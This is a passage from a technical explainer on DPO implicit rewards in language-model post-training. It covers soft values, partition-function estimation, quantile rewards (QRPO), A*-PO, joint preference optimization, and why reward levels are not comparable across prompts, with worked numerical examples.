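Both correct solutions should get a reward of 1, but one has an implicit reward of 0.05 and the other 0.75. The implicit reward is high when a response is good and the reference policy rarely produces it.

### The implicit reward as an advantage

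Brantley and colleagues call r(x,y) − V(x) the optimal advantage, and they train a policy by fitting its log-ratio to this quantity directly. In reinforcement learning, an advantage measures how much better an action is than the value of the situation in which the agent took it. The usual advantage averages to zero over the policy's own actions, but this one averages to β · KL(π∗ ‖ π_ref) because the soft value V(x) already has the KL penalty subtracted. A response with an implicit reward of zero is therefore somewhat worse than the optimal policy's average response.

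The same interpretation applies to individual tokens, whose log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that under the optimal policy, β times a token's log-ratio is the advantage of choosing that token, given the text so far. For ordinary text, with one reward at the end, this advantage is the change in soft value that the token causes.

Suppose a prompt has a soft value of 0.8. The first half of a response raises it to 1.5 because good endings are now more likely, but the second half is worse than expected and the final reward is 1.2. The two halves score 0.7 and −0.3, which add up to 0.4, the final reward minus the prompt's soft value. Yuan and colleagues prove that, for any pair of policies, the running total of the token scores equals the soft value of the unfinished response, computed from the implicit reward. Before the first token, this value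 is zero for every prompt.

So the token scores don't give the missing level either. Adding 3 to the final reward raises all the soft values by 3 and leaves the changes between them the same. Zhang makes the same point about individual actions. The log-ratio gives differences between action values, and recovering the absolute values requires a baseline for the state, which is the text so far. In Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' derivation of the DPO loss, the value of the starting state cancels only because both responses begin from the same prompt.

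*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the missing level as useful. The paper studies agents, which are language models that call software tools and talk to users over many steps. It proves that the log-ratio of an optimal policy is still the optimal advantage when tools and users respond unpredictably, although the reward can no longer be recovered from the two policies alone. It argues that a reward mixes the difficulty of a situation with the quality of the action, and that the advantage isolates the quality.

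Their experiments give this some support. They scored agents' attempts by comparing publicly released models with earlier versions of the same models. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight attempts at each task, instead of a random one, raised the average success rate over four benchmarks from 33.1 to 38.8 percent for one model and from 54.7 to 62.1 percent for another.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether the scores separate successes from failures across different tasks. On simulated airline customer service, a successful attempt outscored a failed one 72 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model. On a retail version the figure was 66 to 72 percent, and a commercial language model acting as judge did better than the scores for three of the four models. They combined the token values in several ways, such as averages and maxima, and chose the best combination for each task, so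 these scores were not plain implicit rewards.

An advantage only partly removes the effect of difficulty. Subtracting V(x) removes the general level of the rewards, but the new zero point depends on how often the reference policy succeeds, so a correct solution's advantage still varies with the problem's difficulty. In the mathematics example, equally correct solutions score 0.05 on the easy problem and 0.75 on the hard one.

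## Can a reference response stand in for the partition function?

Rafailov and colleagues write that earlier RLHF work normalized rewards with a human-written answer, which is "essentially a single sample Monte-Carlo estimate of the normalizing term". That term is the soft value V(x) = β log Z(x), the highest reward minus penalty that any policy can reach on the prompt. If this is right, subtracting the reward of a reference response is a rough version of what DPO's log-ratio against the reference policy does exactly.

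Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy. A Monte Carlo estimate averages over a random sample instead, and here the sample is the single response y0, so the estimate of Z(x) is exp(r(x,y0)/β). β times the logarithm of this estimate is r(x,y0), which serves as an estimate of V(x). The centered reward r(x,y) − r(x,y0) is therefore r(x,y) − V(x) with V(x) replaced by its estimate.

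Rafailov and colleagues make the remark while explaining why reinforcement learning with PPO can be unstable. The term V(x) does not affect which policy is best, but leaving it out can make the training updates noisy. A crude estimate of V(x) may be good enough to reduce that noise, but it is less clear that such an estimate puts the zero of the reward in the right place.

### A human answer is not a sample

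Much of the earlier work did not subtract a separate reference reward for each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted one constant from all rewards, and a constant cannot estimate a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt. Subtracting a constant is easy to confuse with subtracting each prompt's reference reward. A tutorial on reproducing their work, Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, gives the formula rm(x) − rm(x_ref), where rm(x_ref) is the reference's reward, but directly below it describes a single constant that makes the average reward of the reference summaries zero. The Monte Carlo interpretation applies only to the formula.

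A human answer is not a sample from π_ref, even with one reference per prompt. Reddit summaries are close to a best case, because Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on the human summaries, so its samples should resemble them. But raters preferred this model's summaries to the human ones only 43 percent of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). If the gap were the same for every post, the human summary's reward would be about 0.28 higher than the model's. Here the error happens to help, because V(x) is also higher than the average sample's reward. A canned refusal's reward would usually be lower than that average.

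### The average sample falls short

If y0 is a random draw from π_ref, exp(r(x,y0)/β) equals Z(x) on average, but r(x,y0) underestimates V(x) on average.

The earlier two-response example (reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, rewards 0 and 2, β = 1) shows why. The single-sample estimate of Z(x) is 1 with probability 0.8 and 7.39 with probability 0.2, which averages to 2.28, the true value. Taking logarithms gives estimates of V(x) of 0 and 2, which average to 0.4, while the true value is 0.82. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, because taking logarithms shrinks large values more than small ones.

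Zhang gives the exact size of the shortfall. With m(x) again the average reward of the reference policy's responses,

V(x) = m(x) + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π∗).

The reference policy incurs no penalty, so it scores the average m(x) on the objective. The highest score any policy can reach is V(x), which *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the ceiling. The shortfall, V(x) − m(x), is therefore exactly how much training can improve the objective on that prompt. The reward of a sampled reference response equals V(x) on average only for prompts where training cannot improve the objective.

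Sampling from a better policy reduces the shortfall. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a group of responses from the policy being trained, π, to estimate a lower bound on log Z(x) given by Jensen's inequality. The estimate is the group's mean reward minus an estimate of the KL penalty. On average it is too low by β · KL(π ‖ π∗), which shrinks to zero as π approaches the optimal policy π∗, whereas the gap stays the same if the samples come from the fixed reference policy.

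### How large β must be

The soft value V(x) approaches the mean reward m(x) as β grows, because exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, so Z(x) is close to 1 + m(x)/β. V(x) approaches the highest reward, M, as β shrinks, because the best response then outweighs all others. V(x) is then close to M + β log p, where p is that response's reference probability.

Rewards with a normal distribution show how quickly the single-sample estimate deteriorates between these limits. For mean μ and standard deviation σ, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, give a partition function that implies

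V(x) = μ + σ²/(2β).

With σ = 1:

| β | V(x) minus the mean reward | Chance that one sample scores at least V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 5 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

So at β = 0.1, DPO's default, a sampled reference response would put the zero about five standard deviations too low. Averaging the rewards of many references removes the noise but leaves this gap of 5. The gap at a given β depends on the spread of the rewards. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap at β = 0.1 would be only 0.05, or half a standard deviation.

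The gap between V(x) and the mean reward affects comparisons between prompts only if it differs from prompt to prompt. At β = 0.1, the gap is 5 for a prompt with σ = 1 and 1.25 for one with σ = 0.5. Replacing V(x) with the mean reward therefore raises scores on the first prompt by 3.75 relative to the second.

### The exact relation between the two references

For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of y minus that of y0 is exactly the centered reward r(x,y) − r(x,y0), for any β. V(x) cancels in the subtraction, so it doesn't need to be estimated. This holds whether a person or a model wrote y0, provided π_ref gives it nonzero probability.

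The implicit reward of y0 equals r(x,y0) − V(x), which is the error of the single-sample estimate. In the two-response example, the estimate is 0.82 too low if y0 is the worse response and 1.18 too high if it is the better one. These errors average to −0.42 when weighted by the reference probabilities, which is the shortfall from Jensen's inequality.

REBEL, a training method that Matrenok and colleagues use for comparison, relies on the same identity. It takes two responses with known rewards and fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards. Like DPO, it requires two responses to the same prompt and does not need V(x).

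In principle, one response is enough to recover V(x), because r(x,y) − β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals V(x) for every y. But calculating this requires the optimal policy, which training is supposed to find. Zhang's formula for estimating V(x) during training requires the prompt's mean reward and a KL divergence over complete responses, and he points out that a single response cannot supply them.

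### Why sampling more responses doesn't help

A developer who knew V(x) could train on one response at a time, by making the policy's log-ratio match the target r(x,y) − V(x). The loss would be

(r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

Several methods with this kind of loss avoid estimating V(x). According to Zhang, the practical versions of GPO and SPPO set it to zero and 1/2, respectively. SPPO's rewards are win rates against the current policy, and a policy beats itself half the time on average, so 1/2 is again the mean reward. DRO instead learns V(x) together with the policy, which Matrenok and colleagues consider less simple and less stable.

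The direct approach is to draw n responses from π_ref, average exp(r/β) and take the logarithm. Matrenok and colleagues calculate how noisy this is for normal rewards. For large n, the standard deviation of the estimate of V(x) is

(β/√n) · √(exp(σ²/β²) − 1).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is e^100, and they put the number of samples needed for each prompt at about 10^40. (e^100 is actually closer to 10^43, not that it matters.)

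The number is so large because the reference policy almost never produces the responses that contribute nearly all of Z(x). In this example, those responses have rewards around the optimal policy's mean of μ + σ²/β, which is ten standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. π_ref reaches that level about once in 10^23 samples. With ten samples, the highest reward largely determines the estimate, which is around 1.3 above μ instead of 5.

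The exact figure applies only to the idealized case, because no reward model is reliable ten standard deviations above its usual range and many rewards have an upper limit. Matrenok and colleagues argue that any distribution with a long right tail causes the same problem, and they report that the rewards in their experiments have such a tail.

### Rewards with a known partition function

Their solution, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), starts from the fact that Z(x) depends only on how often each reward occurs under π_ref. The texts themselves don't matter. If the distribution of rewards were known, Z(x) would follow from a formula. Matrenok and colleagues therefore replace the reward with its quantile, whose distribution they do know:

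R_q(x,y) = the probability that a response drawn from π_ref has a reward no higher than r(x,y).

A response that scores higher than 80 percent of the reference policy's responses has a quantile reward of 0.8. If rewards are continuous, 30 percent of the reference policy's responses have a quantile below 0.3, 60 percent have one below 0.6, and so on. Their quantile rewards are therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of exp(R_q/β) is

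Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This value is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and the soft value is 0.77, and at β = 0.01 the soft value is 0.95. A typical sample has a quantile of 0.5, so even with these bounded rewards the mean is well below the soft value.

A response's target log-ratio is positive only when its reward is above the soft value. At β = 0.1, a response should become more likely only if it is in the top 23 percent of what the reference policy writes. Matrenok and colleagues checked this on preference pairs in which the chosen responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely during training and the rejected ones less likely. With β at 0.01 or below, where the soft value is at least 0.95, both became less likely.

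Quantiles still have to be estimated from samples, but this is much easier than estimating Z(x). QRPO estimates the quantile as the share of n reference responses that score no higher than the training response. The standard deviation of this share is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.11 for 20 references. With a single reference, the quantile reward is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise.

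One reference response was enough on Magpie-Air, a chat dataset whose responses came from a stronger model than the one in training. Nearly all of those responses score above the reference policy's usual range, so further references add little. When the training responses came from the reference policy itself, more references steadily improved the results. A single reference response can therefore help only to estimate where the training response falls relative to the reference policy's range, while the normalizing term comes from the formula.

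Matrenok and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,641 programming problems from the website LeetCode. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed, and they used 20 reference responses per problem. Average pass rates on held-out problems were:

| Method | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

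QRPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 points, with reported uncertainties of 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO, so it is only suggestive. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the normalizing term, because QRPO changes the reward too. REBEL trains on the actual pass rates but still did worse than DPO, which trains only on which of two programs was better. On chat, QRPO's length-corrected win rates matched or beat DPO's in all four combinations of model and dataset.

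QRPO makes the soft value the same for every prompt by discarding each prompt's reward level and spread. Suppose the starting model's programs pass between 90 and 100 percent of the tests on one problem and between 0 and 10 percent on another. The median program has a quantile reward of 0.5 on both. If the programs for a third problem all pass between 50 and 51 percent, that one-point difference counts for as much as the ten-point range on each of the other two.

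Matrenok and colleagues show how to reshape the quantiles, for instance into a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. A developer could use this to restore a reward level for each prompt, but would have to get that level from somewhere else. Matrenok and colleagues also warn that quantiles become less informative as the policy improves, since most of its responses fall near the top of the reference distribution. Their remedy is to train in rounds and update the reference policy between rounds.

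### Eight samples for right-or-wrong rewards

Estimating V(x) directly is much easier when the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, because the only unknown for each problem is then how often the reference policy solves it. Brantley and colleagues use this in A\*-PO, their two-stage method for training models on mathematics problems.

In the first stage, the reference policy writes eight solutions to each problem. The estimate of V(x) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), with β = 1/2. It is 0 if none of the eight solutions is correct, 0.29 if one is, 0.72 if four are, and 1 if all are. In the second stage, the current policy writes one solution per problem, and training fits β times its log-ratio to the reward minus the estimate, with β now set to 0.001.

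Eight samples give a usable estimate because exp(r/β) can only be 1 or 7.4, so no rare response can dominate the average. For a problem that the reference policy solves 10 percent of the time, the true soft value at β = 1/2 is 0.25. The estimate averages 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.20. That is rough, but the same ten or so samples in the normal example missed by more than 3. Brantley and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the error is at most of the order of

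β · min(exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v) / √N,

where N is the number of samples and v is a lower limit on the reference policy's success rate. For a very small β the exponential is enormous, but the second term keeps the bound finite as long as the reference policy sometimes succeeds.

However, the estimate differs from the soft value for the β used in the second stage. At β = 0.001, the soft value of a problem with a 10 percent success rate is 0.998, almost the maximum, while the first stage gives an estimate of about 0.25. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a loss of the same form, that the optimal policy still has a loss equal to the squared error of the estimate. Here that would be about 0.56.

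A\*-PO can tolerate this error because it trains on responses the current policy has just written. If the estimate for a problem is too low, every solution to it looks better than it should by the same amount, and each update raises the sampled solution's probability too far. But probabilities sum to one, so these extra increases cancel on average over the policy's own samples. Brantley and colleagues use this cancellation in a proof for a simple class of policies. The estimate is therefore mainly needed to reduce noise in the updates, which is the purpose Rafailov and colleagues had in mind for the normalizing term.

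A better estimate still improved accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. Accuracy rose with the number of samples and leveled off at about eight. Brantley and colleagues also varied the first-stage β from infinity, where the estimate is the mean reward of the samples, down to 1/8. Accuracy improved as β fell, so the mean reward was the worst of the choices they tried. They explain the plateau by noting that the trained models' accuracy ended up between the reference policy's chance of producing at least one correct solution in four attempts and its chance in eight. An estimate from eight samples can represent success at that level, while the mean reward represents only the reference policy's current performance.

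They compared A\*-PO with PPO, REBEL and GRPO, a method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 7,500 problems were:

| Method | MATH500 accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.8% | |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 hours |
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 hours |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 hours |
| A\*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 hours |

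With smaller models, A\*-PO was slightly less accurate than the best method on the same test but still the fastest. On longer competition problems it averaged 21.6 percent to PPO's 21.5, and training took 49 hours instead of 88. The time savings are clearer than the accuracy gains. During training, A\*-PO generates one response per problem where GRPO and REBEL generate two, and it doesn't need the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. The first-stage samples can also save time by showing which problems are too hard to train on. In one experiment, dropping every problem with no correct solution among its eight samples cut training time by 28 percent without lowering accuracy.

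Unlike QRPO, A\*-PO keeps a different level for each prompt, and these levels can be compared across prompts because a correct solution earns 1 on every problem. With a reward model trained on comparisons, even a perfect estimate of V(x) would not make levels comparable, because V(x) contains the same arbitrary offset c(x) as the rewards.

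## What can each kind of reward compare across prompts?

This example uses three prompts whose responses have known true rewards on a common scale. Prompt A asks for an email, B for a proof and C for a recipe. Each prompt has only two possible responses, one weak and one strong, and β is 1.

| Prompt | True reward, weak | True reward, strong | Reference probability of the strong response | Soft value |
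|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (email) | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.910 |
| B (proof) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.299 |
| C (recipe) | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.620 |

The strong proof still has gaps, while even the weak recipe is good. The next table gives four scores for each of the three strong responses.

| Strong response | Raw reward | Minus the weak response's reward | Implicit reward | Minus the reference policy's mean reward |
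|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (email) | 3 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.2 |
| B (proof) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.201 | 1.35 |
| C (recipe) | 5 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.5 |
| Order | C, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, A | B, C, A |

The recipe has the highest raw reward because it is the best text. Subtracting the weak response's reward puts the email first, because it improves most on its weak alternative, and the recipe last, because the weak recipe was nearly as good.

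The proof has the highest implicit reward because training raises its probability the most, from 0.1 to 0.332, or 3.3 times. The recipe goes from 0.5 to 0.731 and the email only from 0.9 to 0.985. For a prompt with two responses, a reward gap g and a reference probability p for the better one, the better response's implicit reward is

−β log(p + (1 − p) · exp(−g/β)).

The formula depends on the gap and the reference probability p, but not on the level of the rewards. The email has the largest gap of the three, but its implicit reward can't exceed 0.105 because its p is 0.9.

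Adding an offset of 10 to both rewards for A raises the strong email's raw reward to 13, which puts it first, but doesn't change the other three columns.

The last column subtracts the average reward of the reference policy's responses, which is 2.8 for the email, 0.15 for the proof and 4.5 for the recipe. This gives the same order as the implicit reward, although it uses no trained policy. In this example, the order depends on whether a score of zero represents the weak response or the reference policy's usual output, not on whether the score is a reward or a log-ratio.

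The two columns can rank responses differently. On a fourth prompt with a gap of 4 and a reference probability of 0.8, the strong response would score 0.8 above the mean, more than the recipe does, but its implicit reward would be 0.219, less than the recipe's. The distance from the mean, (1 − p) · g, grows in proportion to the gap, while the implicit reward levels off.

### Which measure answers which question

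The table below assumes that the rewards come from same-prompt comparisons and fit them correctly, and that the implicit reward comes from the optimal policy.

| Question | Raw reward | Reward minus a reference response's reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response to this prompt is better? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the gap on one prompt larger than the gap on another? | Yes, with a common unit | Yes, with a common unit | Yes, with a common unit |
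| How much better is the response than a named answer? | After subtracting that answer's reward | Yes, if that answer is the reference | After subtracting that answer's implicit reward |
| How much more likely has training made the response? | No | No | Yes |
| How good is the response in absolute terms? | No | No | No |

Comparing gaps across prompts means first subtracting one response's score from the other's within each prompt. The strong and weak emails have implicit rewards of 0.090 and −1.910, which differ by 2, as do their true rewards. All the measures give gaps of 2, 1.5 and 1 for the three prompts, so these differences can be compared across prompts even where single scores may mislead a reader.

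Comparing gaps is useful for choosing which model should answer a prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues send each prompt to whichever of five language models has the highest predicted reward minus λ times the amount of computing it uses. An offset raises all five predictions for a prompt equally, so it can't change the choice. But the same λ applies to every prompt, so the method treats a reward gain of 1 on a poem as worth the same amount of computing as a gain of 1 on code.

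For the fourth question, rewards alone are not enough. A developer would also need the soft value, which depends on the reference policy's probabilities.

### Does a unit of reward mean the same thing everywhere?

A reward gap of 1 means raters choose the better response 73 percent of the time. The gap represents the same difference in quality on every prompt only if raters' judgments are equally noisy across prompts. Sun and colleagues make this explicit by assuming one standard logistic distribution for all prompts and responses.

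*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* drops the assumption. In its model, the probability that a rater prefers y1 to y2 is

σ((r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)) / q(x)),

where q(x) is a positive number that is larger on prompts where judgments are noisier. Multiplying all rewards for one prompt and its q(x) by the same factor leaves every preference probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore leave two things open for each prompt, the zero and the unit, and subtracting a reference fixes only the zero.

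Suppose raters disagree a lot about the right tone for an email, so that q is 2 for prompt A and 1 for the others. They now choose the strong email 73 percent of the time instead of 88, and the reward model learns a gap of 1 instead of 2. With each prompt's weak-response reward subtracted, the strong responses score 1, 1.5 and 1, so the proof now ranks highest instead of the email. The order within each prompt is still correct.

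How often raters agree depends on both the noise in their judgments and the size of the gap in quality between the responses, so measuring agreement alone can't separate the two. Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from several models with those of one PPO-trained model. Two people agreed 65 percent of the time when the other summary came from DPO, and 87 percent of the time when it came from a much weaker setting of the PPO model. Since the task was the same, agreement was probably higher in the second comparison because the gap was larger. Across different tasks, a low agreement rate could equally mean noisier judgments.

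Labels for the strength of a preference can fix the unit in principle. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* studies scores of the form

(reward gap − margin) / q(x),

where the margin is a known amount, in reward units, that increases with the strength of the preference. Suppose there are three responses a, b and c, with a margin of 1 for a over b, for b over c and for a over c. Add the first two scores and subtract the third. The reward gaps cancel and leave −1/q(x), which gives the scale. If the margin for a over c were 2, the margins would cancel as well and q(x) would remain unknown.

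This result assumes the scores are known, but real data contain only choices and strength labels. A single pair of responses also can't determine the scale, and most prompts in the training data had only one pair. The paper's practical method therefore trains a network to predict the scale from prompt features. The paper warns that the fitted scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it, as well as unclear instructions or difficult tasks.

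Even with equal noise, the unit measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much the difference matters to them. Correcting a typo in a poem and correcting a dangerous dose in medical advice might each win 95 percent of comparisons, which would give both a reward gap of about 3. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that Bradley–Terry rewards do not automatically correspond to utilities, but a developer who adds up or compares gaps across prompts assumes that they do.

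### Equally good references

Subtracting a reference response's reward can recover the true order of responses to different prompts if the references are equally good. Suppose the reference response to each of the three prompts had a true reward of 1. The strong responses would then score 2, 0.5 and 4, each 1 below its true reward, so the recipe would rank first and the proof last.

The weak responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 4, so using them as references removes real differences in quality along with the arbitrary offsets. To know that two references are equally good, someone has to compare the quality of answers to different prompts.

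The references don't need to be equally good for us to compare improvements. Suppose a company already shows its customers the weak email, the weak proof and the weak recipe, and can replace only one of them. Replacing the email gains 2 and replacing the recipe gains 1, so the company should replace the email, even though the recipe is better text. A score that gave the recipe credit for starting out better would be wrong for this decision.

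The corresponding condition for the implicit reward is that all prompts have the same soft value. In the example, the soft values range from 0.299 to 4.620. QRPO's quantile rewards make them equal by discarding the differences in reward level between prompts, which an absolute measure would need.

### What absolute quality would require

Some other source has to supply the level. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can supply it by comparing responses to different prompts. The study paired Reddit posts with other posts, and user questions with other questions. Human annotators and ChatGPT then judged which response answered its own prompt better, or called the two equal.

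When both responses had won their own same-prompt comparison, or both had lost, annotators still had a clear preference 71 percent of the time. In one case where both had lost, one response suggested a bath for a dog that kept scratching, and the other answered a request for chili recipes by claiming to have no experience of cooking. The annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

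Bansal and colleagues also paired a response that won on one prompt with a response that lost on another. Annotators preferred the loser in 19 percent of these comparisons and called the two equal in 28 percent. A winner on one prompt is therefore often no better than a loser on another, as one would expect if the responses they were originally compared against vary in quality.

Human annotators agree somewhat less often when they compare responses to different prompts than when they compare responses to the same prompt. On Reddit summaries, agreement was 62 percent for different prompts and 69 percent for the same prompt. On user questions, it was 68.8 and 70.1 percent. Bansal and colleagues expect the comparison to be harder when the prompts call for different qualities, as when one asks how to cook fried rice and the other how to steal a neighbor's wifi. The annotator then has to weigh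 helpfulness against harm as well as judge how well each response does its job.

Their training method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), shows where a log-ratio could store the missing level. Instead of the probability of a response given its prompt, JPO uses the probability of the prompt and response together:

β log(π(x,y)/π_ref(x,y)) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

The first term on the right is DPO's implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt but remains when the prompts differ. All prompts and responses now share one probability distribution, so the optimum has a single normalizing constant instead of one for every prompt.

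In the example, the partition functions Z(x) for the three prompts are 18.35, 1.35 and 101.51. If the reference model assigns the prompts equal probability, that constant is log((18.35 + 1.35 + 101.51)/3), or 3.70. The strong responses score −0.70, −2.20 and 1.30. Each score is 3.70 below the true reward, so the scores rank the responses correctly. The model represents the level by raising the probability of the recipe prompt and lowering that of the proof prompt.

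Bansal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on both kinds of comparison. They report win rates 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogue. These win rates measure the quality of the model's answers and don't test whether its scores have the right levels.

Absolute ratings are the other source. They contain a level, although Bansal and colleagues object that ratings can contradict people's rankings and that two responses with the same rating leave no preference to learn. DRO preserves the level and learns the soft value V(x) together with the policy. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, use it to train on single responses, each with a numerical reward. They prove that only the optimal policy and the true soft value fit the rewards exactly, provided the training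 data cover the same responses as the reference policy. Adding the learned V(x) to the implicit reward then gives back the rating. For the three strong responses, the sums are 0.090 + 2.910 = 3, 1.201 + 0.299 = 1.5 and 0.380 + 4.620 = 5.

A single constant can't replace V(x). The average soft value in the example is 2.61, and subtracting it from the two proofs' rewards gives targets of −2.61 and −1.11 for their log-ratios. Both proofs would have to become less likely, which is impossible when they are the only two responses. Richemond and colleagues make this objection to KTO.

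With rewards from same-prompt comparisons, adding V(x) back would only restore the arbitrary offsets.

### Averages over prompts

Developers often compare two policies by their average reward over a set of prompts. If both policies answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores their responses, each offset c(x) appears in both averages and cancels in the difference.

In the example, the reference policy has an average reward of 2.48 over the three prompts and the optimal policy has 2.73, a gain of 0.25. Adding 10 to every reward for the email raises the averages to 5.82 and 6.07 but leaves the gain at 0.25. This comparison doesn't require a reference response, but it does assume that rewards have the same unit on every prompt, because prompts with larger reward gaps have more influence on the average.

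Comparing two policies by their average rewards fails when they are tested on different prompts, even if the rewards have a common zero. The reference policy averages 3.65 on the email and the recipe, while the optimal policy averages 1.73 on the email and the proof. The optimal policy is better but scores lower because its prompts are harder. Arbitrary offsets would distort the comparison further.

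Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked for this effect in real reward models. They split 356 prompts by length and found that all 17 models they checked gave lower average rewards on the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the same responses hardly differed between the halves. A policy tested mainly on long prompts could therefore score lower without being less helpful.

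They then split the prompts in half by length or by topic, randomly assigned one half to each of five language models, and ranked the models. In 20 such assignments, the number of rankings that differed from the one based on all prompts ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the reward model. Centering on reference responses did not clearly change how well the rankings matched those of a language-model judge. Testing every policy on the same prompts avoids the problem.

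Averages of implicit rewards are harder to interpret because a policy can supply both the responses and the scores. A policy's average implicit reward on its own responses measures only how far training moved it from the reference policy. For the optimal policy in the example, this average is 0.124.

A policy that always writes the weak response would have an average true reward of 1.67, well below the reference policy's 2.48. But its own implicit rewards for those responses are log(1/0.1), log(1/0.9) and log(1/0.5), which average 1.03. By this measure it looks more than eight times as good as the optimal policy, because it has moved further from the reference policy.

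The average reward over the reference policy's responses is no better a guide to quality, because it also depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Developers often track this average during training, according to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues.

Using one fixed policy to score every set of responses to the same prompts avoids this problem. Under the optimal policy's implicit reward, the optimal policy's own responses average 0.124, the reference policy's −0.126 and the weak responses −0.943. The first two averages differ by 0.25, which is exactly the optimal policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy. Each prompt's soft value cancels when one average is subtracted from another, just as an offset does.

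## Does a trained DPO model's log-ratio keep the zero that theory gives it?

A DPO model's log-ratio has its zero at the soft value V(x) only if training reaches the optimal policy, and the usual training data don't guarantee that it will. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, and most datasets contain only one or a few pairs of responses per prompt.

Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives each of two compared responses a probability of 0.1. Here are two policies that training could produce:

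| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen response | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the rejected response | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 1.099 | −1.204 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −2.303 |
| Gap | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Loss | 0.288 | 0.288 |

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number M never changes the loss. Starting from the first policy, M can be any number above 0 and up to 2.5, at which point the two probabilities sum to 1.

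Both policies satisfy the normalization condition, but they assign different total probabilities to the responses that no pair contains. That total is 0.8 under the reference policy, 0.6 under the first policy and 0.96 under the second.

Each policy is also optimal for some reward. If the other responses all have the same reward, the first policy is optimal when that reward is 0.29 below the rejected response's reward, and the second is optimal when it is 2.48 above. The soft value depends on the other responses' rewards, and comparing two responses gives no information about those.

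So every prompt has a free constant, as it did with reward models. Each training update changes parameters that affect every response, so the constant's final value depends on the starting point, the optimizer, and how the network generalizes.

### The same loss with a different zero

The DPO loss also follows from an objective whose optimal policy has a different zero. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove this for an objective that penalizes departures from the reference policy only on the responses in the dataset. Let M(x) be the highest reward among the responses outside it. If no response in the dataset has a higher reward than that, their solution implies that the implicit reward of a response in the dataset is

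r(x,y) − M(x) − β.

The zero is now at M(x) + β instead of V(x). Every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, has an implicit reward of −β or lower, so its probability is at most 1/e (37 percent) of its reference probability. The assumption about M(x) is mild, because at least one of the very many other possible responses is probably as good as the two that a rater saw.

This means that the loss alone can't justify taking a score of zero to mean "as good as V(x)", but it doesn't prove that DPO training ends at the second objective's solution.

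### Comparisons that cover every response

Comparisons would fix the level if they linked every possible response, because once all the gaps are known, only one level makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose further comparisons showed that all the other responses in the example are exactly as good as the rejected one. The chosen response's ratio of trained to reference probability must then be three times that of every other response. If the others' ratio is k, the trained probabilities are 0.3k for the chosen response, 0.1k for the rejected one and 0.8k for the rest. These must sum to 1, so k is 1/1.2, or 0.83. The implicit rewards are 0.92 for the chosen response and −0.18 for all others.

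A chain of comparisons through all the responses would be enough, but no dataset can include every text a model could write.

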